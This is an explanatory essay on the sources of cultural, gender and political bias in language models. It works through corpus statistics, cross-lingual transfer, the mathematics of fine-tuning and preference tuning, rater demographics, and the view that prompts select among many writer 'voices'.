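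The continuations included 2,370 different foods. The 98 that came up for more than half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice and meat, made up 79.2% of the responses. The researchers also searched the corpus for foods that appear much more in documents about one culture than in documents about others, such as miso soup for Japan. These made up 4.1% of responses on average, but 42% for Mexico and zero for Trinidad. The model tended to produce more of a culture's own foods when more documents mentioned that culture (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect).

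The model also mentioned items from well-documented cultures in answers about other cultures. It described South Koreans as wearing kimonos, which are associated with Japan in the corpus, and Chileans as eating churrasco, which is associated with Brazil. The more often a culture's food or clothing appeared in the corpus, the more often the model attributed it to other cultures.

These results fit the inheritance view, and they go beyond the breakfast example because every prompt named the culture. They suggest that where the corpus has little about a place, a model falls back on whatever is common in the corpus as a whole. They don't show that the model treats everyone as Western, since people eat chicken and rice almost everywhere, and a Trinidadian may well have chicken for dinner. The evidence also consists of correlations in one fairly small model.

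### The word-embedding association test

Caliskan and colleagues made their case with word embeddings, before today's chatbots existed. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Words that appear near similar words get arrows that point in similar directions. The researchers used ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each, which a program called GloVe had computed from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl.

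Their word-embedding association test (WEAT) adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Psychologists measure whether people are faster when, say, female names share a key with family words than when they share one with career words. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

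The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If "John" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words (invented numbers), its score is +0.10. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

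d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

It can range from −2 to +2, and zero means that the two sets have the same associations on average. To test whether chance could explain a result, the researchers checked how often other divisions of the target words into two equal sets would produce a larger difference than the real one. Eight male and eight female names can be divided into two equal sets in 12,870 ways, and fewer than one in a thousand of these produced a larger difference.

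| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but we shouldn't compare their sizes, because the "subjects" in the second column are words, not people. Caliskan and colleagues also reproduced people's preference for flowers over insects and the association of European-American names with pleasant words. The gender scores of occupations tracked American employment statistics. All the tests also gave significant results when repeated with a different program and a Google News corpus.

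This evidence is persuasive because GloVe learns only from counts of which words occur near each other. It has no raters, instructions or assistant's persona, so the associations must already have been in the text. Caliskan and colleagues also argued that before blaming an institution for a prejudice, researchers should check whether people could have picked it up simply by learning the language.

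They also suggested that language reflects which group is dominant. In the human test, Japanese and Korean people living in their own countries each find the other group less pleasant. African Americans, however, show some preference for European-American names, though less than European Americans do. If a minority can absorb a majority's associations from the language around it, a model trained mostly on the majority's text presumably can too. The researchers proposed comparing newspapers from towns with different populations, which would test this more directly than one huge web corpus.

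*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises such studies for using small word lists and often lacking neutral words for comparison. A list of eight hand-picked names is a small sample. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) extended the test to programs that turn whole sentences into vectors, with mixed results. Most of the original associations reappeared, but there was less evidence of the "double bind", in which people judge successful women to be unlikeable.

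The test shows that ordinary text contains these associations and that a simple statistical method can extract them. It doesn't show that a chat model will act on them, because GloVe produces word vectors and doesn't predict the next token or answer users.

GloVe probably strengthens the associations too. Compressing the counts for millions of words into 300 numbers per word amplifies patterns shared by many words, and Caliskan and colleagues report that raw counts gave much weaker results in pilot work. Other kinds of model can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work on image labelling in which the trained models had a larger gender bias than their training data. A model can therefore exaggerate its corpus in ways other than always picking the most likely word.

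### Measuring association in the corpus

To test whether a model's associations come from its corpus, researchers need to measure association in the corpus too. Counting how often two words occur together isn't enough, because "the" occurs with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks applied to word associations in 1990, compares the count with what chance would produce:

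PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. If the words occur independently, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is zero. A positive value means they occur together more often than they would by chance, and a negative value means less often.

Suppose a corpus has a million sentences, of which 10,000 mention breakfast, 8,000 mention cereal and 20,000 mention rice. By chance, 80 sentences would mention both breakfast and cereal. If 5,450 do, the PMI is log(5,450/80), or about 4.2. By chance, 200 would mention both breakfast and rice. If 880 do, the PMI is about 1.5. Rice is more common overall, but cereal is more strongly associated with breakfast. PMI corrects for how common each word is but not for who wrote the sentences, so these figures still reflect the same skewed set of writers.

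In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, with samples of their training data. The test sentences came in pairs, such as one that says Italy is full of lazy people and one that says it is full of diligent people. For each pair, they used PMI to calculate how much more strongly the training data associates, say, "Italy" with "lazy" than with "diligent", and checked whether the model gave the first sentence a higher probability.

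The stronger the corpus association with the stereotype, the more the models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This held for most of the types of bias tested, even after controlling for word frequency and sentence length, and the correlation appeared early in pretraining. This result connects corpus and model more directly than the embedding results do, since the model is a next-token predictor and the counts come from text it learned from. But it is still a correlation, and PMI counts two words occurring together the same way whether the writer is repeating a stereotype or attacking it.

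### From associations to a worldview

Bender and colleagues argue that associations such as these together form a point of view. Some are easy to recognise, such as those in racial slurs. Others are harder to see because they depend on what writers think needs saying. If writers specify "woman doctor" but not "man doctor", a model can learn that doctors are men by default, although nobody wrote that. If a writer calls a woman's complaint about sexism a "tantrum", the word makes the sexism seem normal and the woman childish. A filter for offensive words will miss both examples.

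Americans who describe a breakfast of eggs or cereal likewise seldom add "as is usual in America", because their readers know they are writing about America. Someone reading the original blog post or recipe can usually work out who is speaking and make allowances. When a model combines millions of such sentences, it loses the unstated qualification that they describe America.

Bender and colleagues argue that readers interpret a text using their idea of who wrote it and what that person takes for granted. Readers do the same with a model's output, although no such person exists. If people then publish the output, it enters later corpora and reinforces the associations that shaped it. The researchers also worry about "value-lock", in which a model keeps using the language of its corpus after a social movement has changed how people talk.

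"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes some claims that go further than its evidence. It claims that white supremacist and misogynistic views in US and UK English are more common in training data than in the general population. It bases this on who takes part in online communities and what filters remove, without comparing the views in a corpus with a survey. The phrase "stochastic parrot" also expresses the claim that models string words together without any reference to meaning. The inheritance view doesn't depend on that claim, because even a model that understood breakfast perfectly would have to give cereal a probability of 54.5% to get the lowest loss on that corpus.

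### How associations cross between languages

If group B wrote in its own language, the skew should matter less. The language is part of the context, so a model with the lowest possible loss would predict cereal after group A's word for breakfast and rice after group B's. English habits spread into Swahili or Bengali because real models have limited data and use the same parameters for every language. The cross-entropy argument alone does not imply this spread.

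Sharing parameters across languages is mostly an advantage. If a model represents "breakfast" and its translations in similar ways, it can apply what it learned from plentiful English text to a language with little text. But a training step that makes "cereal" more probable after "breakfast" in English also changes the parameters that the model uses for the translations. Later training on text in the other language can correct this, but if there is very little of that text, the English association may survive.

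To extend the example roughly, suppose the model's probabilities in group B's language end up halfway between group B's own habits and the corpus average. Rice would fall from 70% to about 39%, and cereal would rise from 5% to about 30%, six times group B's own rate. Real models don't average this neatly, so researchers have to measure how much is shared.

There is good evidence that multilingual models share some internal representations across languages, and that this sharing leans towards English. *I play of the cello* (2026) reviews studies in which models shared more between similar languages, and used English-like vocabulary and syntax when writing in other languages. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found Meta's Llama 2 processed prompts in other languages through a "concept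 space" closer to English than to the prompt's language.

*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) describes work by Cao and colleagues in which stereotypes from one language influenced a model's output in others. In *EuroGEST* (2025), Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages. In every model and language, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders and are strong, tough and professional. We would expect this if the stereotypes spread from English, but also if Europeans share them.

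Other results show that the spread between languages is far from complete. Tumurchuluun and colleagues told Llama 3.1 that a grandfather and grandson were trying to book a cab on a phone, then asked who was uncomfortable with the phone. With no evidence either way, the model named the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch but correctly named neither in Turkish. When the researchers added that the grandson was the one struggling, it still named the grandfather in Dutch. They then identified features in three models, which are patterns of internal activity that distinguish a stereotyped answer from the alternative, and switched them off one at a time. Only 6–18% of the features they evaluated had similar effects across languages.

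*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English with Swahili and concludes that bias "transforms rather than transfers". The same model produced different stereotypes and a different tone in each language, especially on culturally specific subjects. The paper attributes this to the model building its idea of a refugee from what people write about refugees in each language. On this account, the model still inherits its writers' associations, but it inherits different ones from each language's writers.

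Training on several languages does not necessarily make bias worse either. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) compared six models trained from scratch and found that the multilingual ones were less biased than single-language models trained on the same number of tokens. The languages were English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, so the experiment provides little evidence about languages with hardly any text. The multilingual models were also trained on less text in each language, so they may simply have learned its stereotypes less thoroughly.

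*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) examines why models can show a stronger Western bias in Arabic than in English. Models did worse on Arab foods and names when the words for them were very common in the text, and the drop was steeper in Arabic than in English. Many Arabic words have several meanings, so a high count for a word doesn't mean that writers often used it for the food or the name. Some apparent English influence may therefore be the model's difficulty with Arabic.

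### Would a larger corpus cure the skew?

A larger corpus reduces sampling error, the accidental difference between a sample and its source, but it doesn't correct a skew in the source itself. The common objection that a skewed sample matters less as the corpus grows, because a big enough crawl will include everybody, confuses these two kinds of error. If the model learns from n random breakfast sentences by our two groups, sampling error will typically make its figure for cereal miss 54.5% by about √(0.545 × 0.455 / n), which is 1.6 percentage points for a thousand sentences and 0.05 points for a million.

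Coverage error occurs because the source includes some people more than others. The corpus figure for cereal, 54.5%, is 41 points above the population figure. Adding more sentences in the same proportions makes the model's estimate of the corpus figure more precise but doesn't reduce the gap.

Extra text would change the proportions if it came from different writers, but Bender and colleagues give several reasons not to expect this to happen by itself. Harassment drives some people off the big platforms. Blogs on which older people discuss ageism attract few links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Google's C4 corpus left out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which also removed writing by gay and transgender people who use those words about themselves. These problems affect large crawls as much as small ones. As noted earlier, the full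 release of FineWeb filled its regional gaps mostly with English text.

A larger corpus helps when the prompt names a group. If the corpus is a thousand times larger, it contains a thousand times as many sentences by group B, so the model has a much better chance of learning what group B eats. The model could then answer questions about group B well and still say "cereal" whenever the prompt doesn't mention a group. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem either, since Rowe and colleagues found that larger models showed stronger gender stereotypes.

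Bender and colleagues conclude that developers should choose what goes into a corpus and collect only as much as they can document. But the effects of changing the mixture can be unpredictable. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. On a stereotype measure where 50% is neutral, one corpus alone gave a score of 61.0% and another gave 61.9%, but a mixture with three quarters of the second gave 63.5%, higher than either. The corpora were all mostly in English, so the experiment mainly compared different selections from the same writers. It doesn't show how far the scores would move if a developer added a large amount of text by people who are now missing.

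## The view that post-training decides what counts as normal

A base model can finish "For breakfast people usually have" in thousands of ways, but users of a chat model see very few of them. On this view, the web's writers supply the possible endings, and a much smaller group of people chooses among them by writing example answers, rating outputs and drafting the guidelines for both jobs.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, point out that developers have far more control over post-training than over what people put on the web. They decide who gives feedback, who writes the examples and which tasks count, so if the resulting defaults are American, developers could have chosen differently.

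### Learning from example answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers, and a program trains the base model to predict the answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the loss as

L = −E[log π(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the example answer y after the prompt x. The loss is the same cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, so the model again does best by matching how often each answer occurs, but now the developer has picked the text. If nine in ten example answers about breakfast mention rice, then nine in ten of the lowest-loss model's answers about breakfast will too, however often rice appears in web text about breakfast.

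Bhatia and colleagues tested how much the choice of training examples affects a model's opinions. They trained four base models on two popular datasets, then asked 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. One dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. The other, Alpaca, contains model-written examples, and 67% of the relevant ones were supportive. The trained models shifted toward the most common stance in their dataset. On immigration, WildChat raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of that change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and barely changed the probability of a neutral one. Developers use both datasets to teach models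 to follow instructions, so these shifts in opinion were unintended.

A small number of post-training examples can be enough to shape what a model treats as normal. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a cliché of machine-written fiction, a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

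### Learning from ratings

The next stage uses comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

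Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 0.69 means that two thirds of choices go to A.

A training program then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. If that were the only aim, the model might drift into strange text that happens to fool the reward model, so the program also penalises it for moving away from where it started. For each prompt it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

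The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the tuned model's probabilities equal the base model's and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how heavily the divergence counts.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible solution:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

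The first factor is the probability that the model gave the answer before tuning. The exponential raises this probability for answers with high rewards, and it grows faster with reward when β is smaller. Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, by the same inequality that showed why pretraining matches the corpus. Therefore π* maximises the objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this result to train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

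The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already, so the people who wrote the fine-tuning examples have partly shaped π_base. The breakfast example is simpler if tuning starts from the base model.

### When raters' tastes enter the reward

In that example the base model gives cereal 54.5% and rice 8.8%, which is odds of about 6.2 to 1. When two answers are compared, Z(x) cancels:

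tuned odds = base odds × exp((r_cereal − r_rice)/β)

Suppose two thirds of raters prefer the answer that mentions cereal, and β is 0.1. The reward gap is log 2, so the exponential is 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. The odds for cereal rise from 6.2 to 1 to more than 6,000 to 1. If two thirds prefer rice instead, the odds become about 165 to 1 in favour of rice. A modest majority of raters can therefore reverse the odds learned from the corpus, and the third who disagreed have almost no effect on what users read.

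Real training seldom reaches this optimum, but a controlled experiment found the same kind of exaggeration. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built eleven training sets in which the share of answers matching one group's majority view ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and trained three base models on them in five ways. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning alone, and others added DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both.

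On questions that the training sets covered, all five methods exaggerated the imbalance. For instance, a set with 70% Democratic answers produced a model that sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, so it didn't come only from counting the most likely answer. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though they still followed the majority in proportion to its size. On questions outside the training sets, the models moved in the same direction, but less.

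Ordinary preference data may not contain such clear disagreements. When Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular datasets, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in style, tone or length. Training on these datasets usually changed the models' opinions little, although one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points. Raters' opinions can't shape the reward much if the two answers they compare say the same thing. On this evidence, example answers do more than ratings to set a model's opinions.

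### When raters merely prefer familiar text

Raters could narrow a model's answers without having any view on the subject. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to rate conventional text more highly, which they call typicality bias. They draw on older findings in psychology that people come to like what they have encountered before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

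They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y|x) + noise

The first term is how well the answer does its job. The second uses the base model's probability as a measure of how typical the text is, since the base model learned from a huge amount of ordinary writing. The number α says how much raters care about typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives

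π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with Z(x) left out.) When α is above zero, the power γ is above one, so likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

If cereal and rice are equally good answers, the term for true quality cancels. At a power of three, which requires α to be twice β, the odds for cereal over rice go from about 6.2 to 1 to about 237 to 1. The percentages depend on the other foods. If ten of them share the remaining 36.7% equally, cereal rises from 54.5% to 99.3% and rice falls from 8.8% to 0.4%. When answers are drawn at random, tuning therefore cuts the share of users who see rice from about one in eleven to one in 240, even though no rater has expressed an opinion about either food.

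To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset, in which raters had scored each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

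This is good evidence that the bias exists, but we can't use it to calculate the power in any real chat model. The researchers measured typicality per token and helpfulness on the dataset's own scale, so we can't simply divide 0.57 by a developer's β. The bias also favours what is most common in the corpus only to the extent that the text raters find familiar is also likely under the base model. That is more plausible for phrasing than for food, since a rater in Manila may find a rice breakfast more familiar than a cereal one, even if cereal is more common in the corpus.

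Chat models often give narrow answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts where every option should come up equally often, tuned models gave the same option in over 94% of calls, although they could describe the correct distribution when asked. For some prompts, the odds favoured one option by more than a million to one, so no temperature setting that developers offer could even them out. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but DPO, the preference stage, reduced it.

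Typicality bias is probably one of several causes of lost variety, and its share is unknown. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that variety shrinks most during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others, and that some models' answers are more varied than the human answers they should match. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that rigid chat formats and the training algorithms contribute to the loss.

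### Opinion polls before and after tuning

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that tuning changes whose views a model reflects. The models it tested are long obsolete, but researchers still use its method and questions.

The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some base and some tuned, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They then scored how closely those probabilities matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The score takes account of the order of the options, so if a group answers "a great deal", a model that puts its probability on "a fair amount" scores higher than one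 that puts it on "not at all".

| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
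| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

The base models came closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's tuned model came closest to liberals, people on high incomes and the well educated. AI21's tuned model still came closest to the same groups as its base model, but it moved away from the very conservative and not from liberals.

The table shows that OpenAI's tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did, including liberals (0.721 against 0.774). The loss was about twice as large for the very conservative as for liberals. People often summarise this as "tuning made the models liberal", which leaves out the worse match with liberals. The match got worse because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people within any group disagree with one another. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval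 rating above 99%, which no group of real liberals would. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature. A slanted reward combined with a power above one could produce this pattern.

The companies had published little about how they made these models, so other differences between the base and tuned versions may have contributed. The tuned models also weren't liberal on every topic, and OpenAI's came closer to conservatives on religion. Every model, including the base models, represented people aged 65 and over poorly, so tuning can't be the only reason for that gap.

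### Dialects and countries

Ryan and colleagues extended the comparison beyond the United States, with nine open models at different stages of training. In one test, the model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player describes the word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) gives the example of "chicken", which Nigerian players described as "what we use to eat our jollof rice" and Americans as a fast food that comes in strips.

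Before tuning, the models scored about the same with each dialect. Supervised fine-tuning of one model, Mistral, then raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. But the base models had guessed only 5–8% of the words, so their scores were similar largely because they did badly with every dialect. Tuning may therefore have revealed a gap in what the models had learned from the corpus, as well as creating one.

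The opinion test is harder to explain that way. It used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, and afterwards they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. All the models made the same switch. They also moved towards the United States relative to China and Jordan, but not relative to Germany or Australia. The shifts were only a few points. The researchers compared models that others had released, so they couldn't tell which part of the tuning caused the shifts.

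*DiaLLM* (2026), a later study of Australian, Indian and British English, also separates the effects of the training stages. Scores on its benchmarks depended mainly on further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning changed the text the models wrote in ways the benchmarks didn't detect. A developer who checks only benchmark scores could therefore miss a change that users of a dialect would notice.

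### Who the raters are

Little is public about the people who rate models' answers in post-training. The fullest account concerns InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and gave them detailed instructions for judging whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. In a voluntary survey, 22% said they were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. By ethnicity, 52.6% were Southeast Asian and 31.6% White. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's own paper on InstructGPT, reports 19 replies to an accompanying survey on job satisfaction, so each of these percentages probably represents a handful of people. An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), surveyed 21 raters and described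 them as more likely to be White and American.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees, resembled the groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated outputs for its commercial models.

The raters' nationality fits this view less well. If raters passed on their own opinions, a workforce with more Filipinos and Bangladeshis than Americans should not have produced American defaults. One likely explanation is that raters apply the company's guidelines and guess at its customers' tastes, as a contractor in Dhaka might when judging whether an answer would help a customer of a Californian company. The people who draft the guidelines would then matter more than the raters, which is still a version of the post-training view. No study here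 tests this explanation by giving the same guidelines to raters in different countries.

Many raters are now language models. Of the four main chat models Ryan and colleagues studied, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings. GPT-4 supplied the feedback for the other three, and these also moved towards American opinion. The researchers also note that most human-written preference datasets since InstructGPT don't report who the raters were.

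A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's opinions. Liu and colleagues trained small models on the outputs of models with a known political slant. The small models picked up the slant even though the training tasks included no explicit opinion questions.

### Can post-training only reweight?

Defenders of the inheritance view reply that tuning can favour one pattern over another but can't supply a pattern that pretraining never taught. They point to the formula, in which the tuned model's probability is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor.

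There is good evidence that a model's starting point persists through post-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined reward models, which developers normally build by retraining a language model. They compared the scores for every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The base models' own probabilities showed the same split.

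Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. In one run, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and the same number did not bring a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, into line with either. So the reward r in the formula, which is supposed to represent the raters, also contains some of the base model's preferences. These results don't show which text gave Llama its preference for freedom.

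A chat model may also fail to pick up the preferences of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind a chat model called Starling on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries closely followed American opinion in a 2023 Gallup poll (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order). Yet Starling's own ranking stayed close to those of other models built on the same base. The researchers attribute this to the tuning prompts, which didn't raise such questions and so left Starling's old preferences in place.

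The reply is weaker as a claim about what tuning could do. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so multiplying can in principle make any answer dominant, as in the rice example with its 165-to-1 odds. In practice, tuning is limited because raters can choose only between answers the model writes. If the model draws two breakfast answers at random, about 10% of pairs will contain one cereal and one rice. For a food with a probability of 0.1%, only about one pair in 900 will contain that food and cereal, and a Trinidadian breakfast that the model never mentions can't win any comparisons.

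Example answers don't have that limit, because a developer can write answers that the model would not. Training on them can also undo an existing slant. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of a model, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought all eleven to an even split, whereas DPO on a balanced set left them near where they had started.

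Calling post-training "only reweighting" also understates how much users notice the reweighting. An unused pattern in the base model has no effect on a default answer until something makes it likely. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) even reports chat models that take sides between countries when their base models are close to neutral.

Raters can also influence a model's pretraining, through the models that came before it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that Alibaba used earlier chat models, which had already been post-trained, to filter the pretraining corpus for Qwen2.5 and to write part of it.

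## The view that a model holds many voices and the prompt selects one

The inheritance and post-training views trace a model's default answer to the web's writers and the developer, respectively. On a third view, the default reveals little about what the model has learned. A corpus contains writers who disagree about almost everything, so a model that predicts them all well has to learn how each kind of writer would continue a text. When a prompt gives no clue about its writer, the model continues it as the most likely kind of writer would, but a clue can lead the model to continue as another kind.

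### A corpus of writers who disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and each type writes a third of the articles. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without author labels.

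The encyclopedia contains contradictions, but the articles the model generated were mostly consistent. Of these articles, 31% fitted type A, 33% fitted type B, and the remaining 36% fitted only type O. The model had also learned to tell the authors apart, and a simple classifier could identify an author's type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal activity at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the model in the average internal state for type A articles, 89% of its output fitted type A.

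Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text by many writers to hold beliefs as a whole, because only the writers it imitates have them. If that is right, when a model writes "people usually have cereal", we learn which writer it is imitating, not what the model itself believes about breakfast.

Real corpora are much messier than this one, but Andreas cites a test by Lin and colleagues that had a similar result. It uses questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", 58% were true, and when it contained conspiracy theories, fewer than 20% were. None of the prompts gave away the answers, so the model had learned more than its answers to the ordinary prompt showed. Andreas cautions that such experiments cover narrow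 abilities, and only in English.

### The mixture formula

We can write the model's answer as a sum over kinds of writer, numbered by k:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(writer k | prompt) × P(answer | writer k, prompt)

The first factor is the weight of each kind of writer, meaning how probable it is that such a person wrote the prompt. The second is how probable the answer is if they did. The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

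P(writer k | prompt) ∝ P(writer k) × P(prompt | writer k)

Each kind of writer starts with a weight equal to its share of the text, and the weight grows if that kind of writer would be likely to write the prompt.

In the breakfast example, group A writes 90% of the sentences about breakfast and group B writes 10%. If both groups are equally likely to write "For breakfast people usually have", their weights don't change, and rice stays at 8.8%. Now suppose the prompt also mentions Manila, and group B is 200 times more likely than group A to mention it. The odds on group B rise from 1:9 to 200:9, so its weight rises from 10% to about 96%. Rice rises to about 67% (0.96 × 70% + 0.04 × 2%), and cereal falls to about 7%.

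| How many times likelier the clue is from group B | Weight of group B | Cereal | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no clue) | 10% | 54.5% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 47% | 34% | 34% |
| 200 | 96% | 7% | 67% |

A clue only has to be about eight times likelier to come from group B than from group A to make rice as likely as cereal. Without a clue, group B's text would have to grow by the same factor to change the default, so one well-chosen word in the prompt can have the same effect as a very large change to the corpus.

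The formula is compatible with the inheritance view, since the starting weights still depend on who writes the text. But a skewed default shows the model's outlook on the inheritance view, while on the mixture view it is a guess about who is writing, which the user can correct in a few words.

The correction works only if the model accurately predicts what each kind of writer would say and the clue indicates who is writing. The formula also describes base models better than chat models. In the formula's terms, post-training gives one writer, the helpful assistant, a large weight in nearly every conversation.

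### Simulated survey respondents

If a model can imitate many kinds of people, researchers might be able to survey the model instead of the people. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed this for American politics, arguing that language models "do not contain just one bias, but many". They wrote first-person backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, using details such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They gave each backstory to GPT-3, followed by the start of a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded which candidate the model gave the higher probability.

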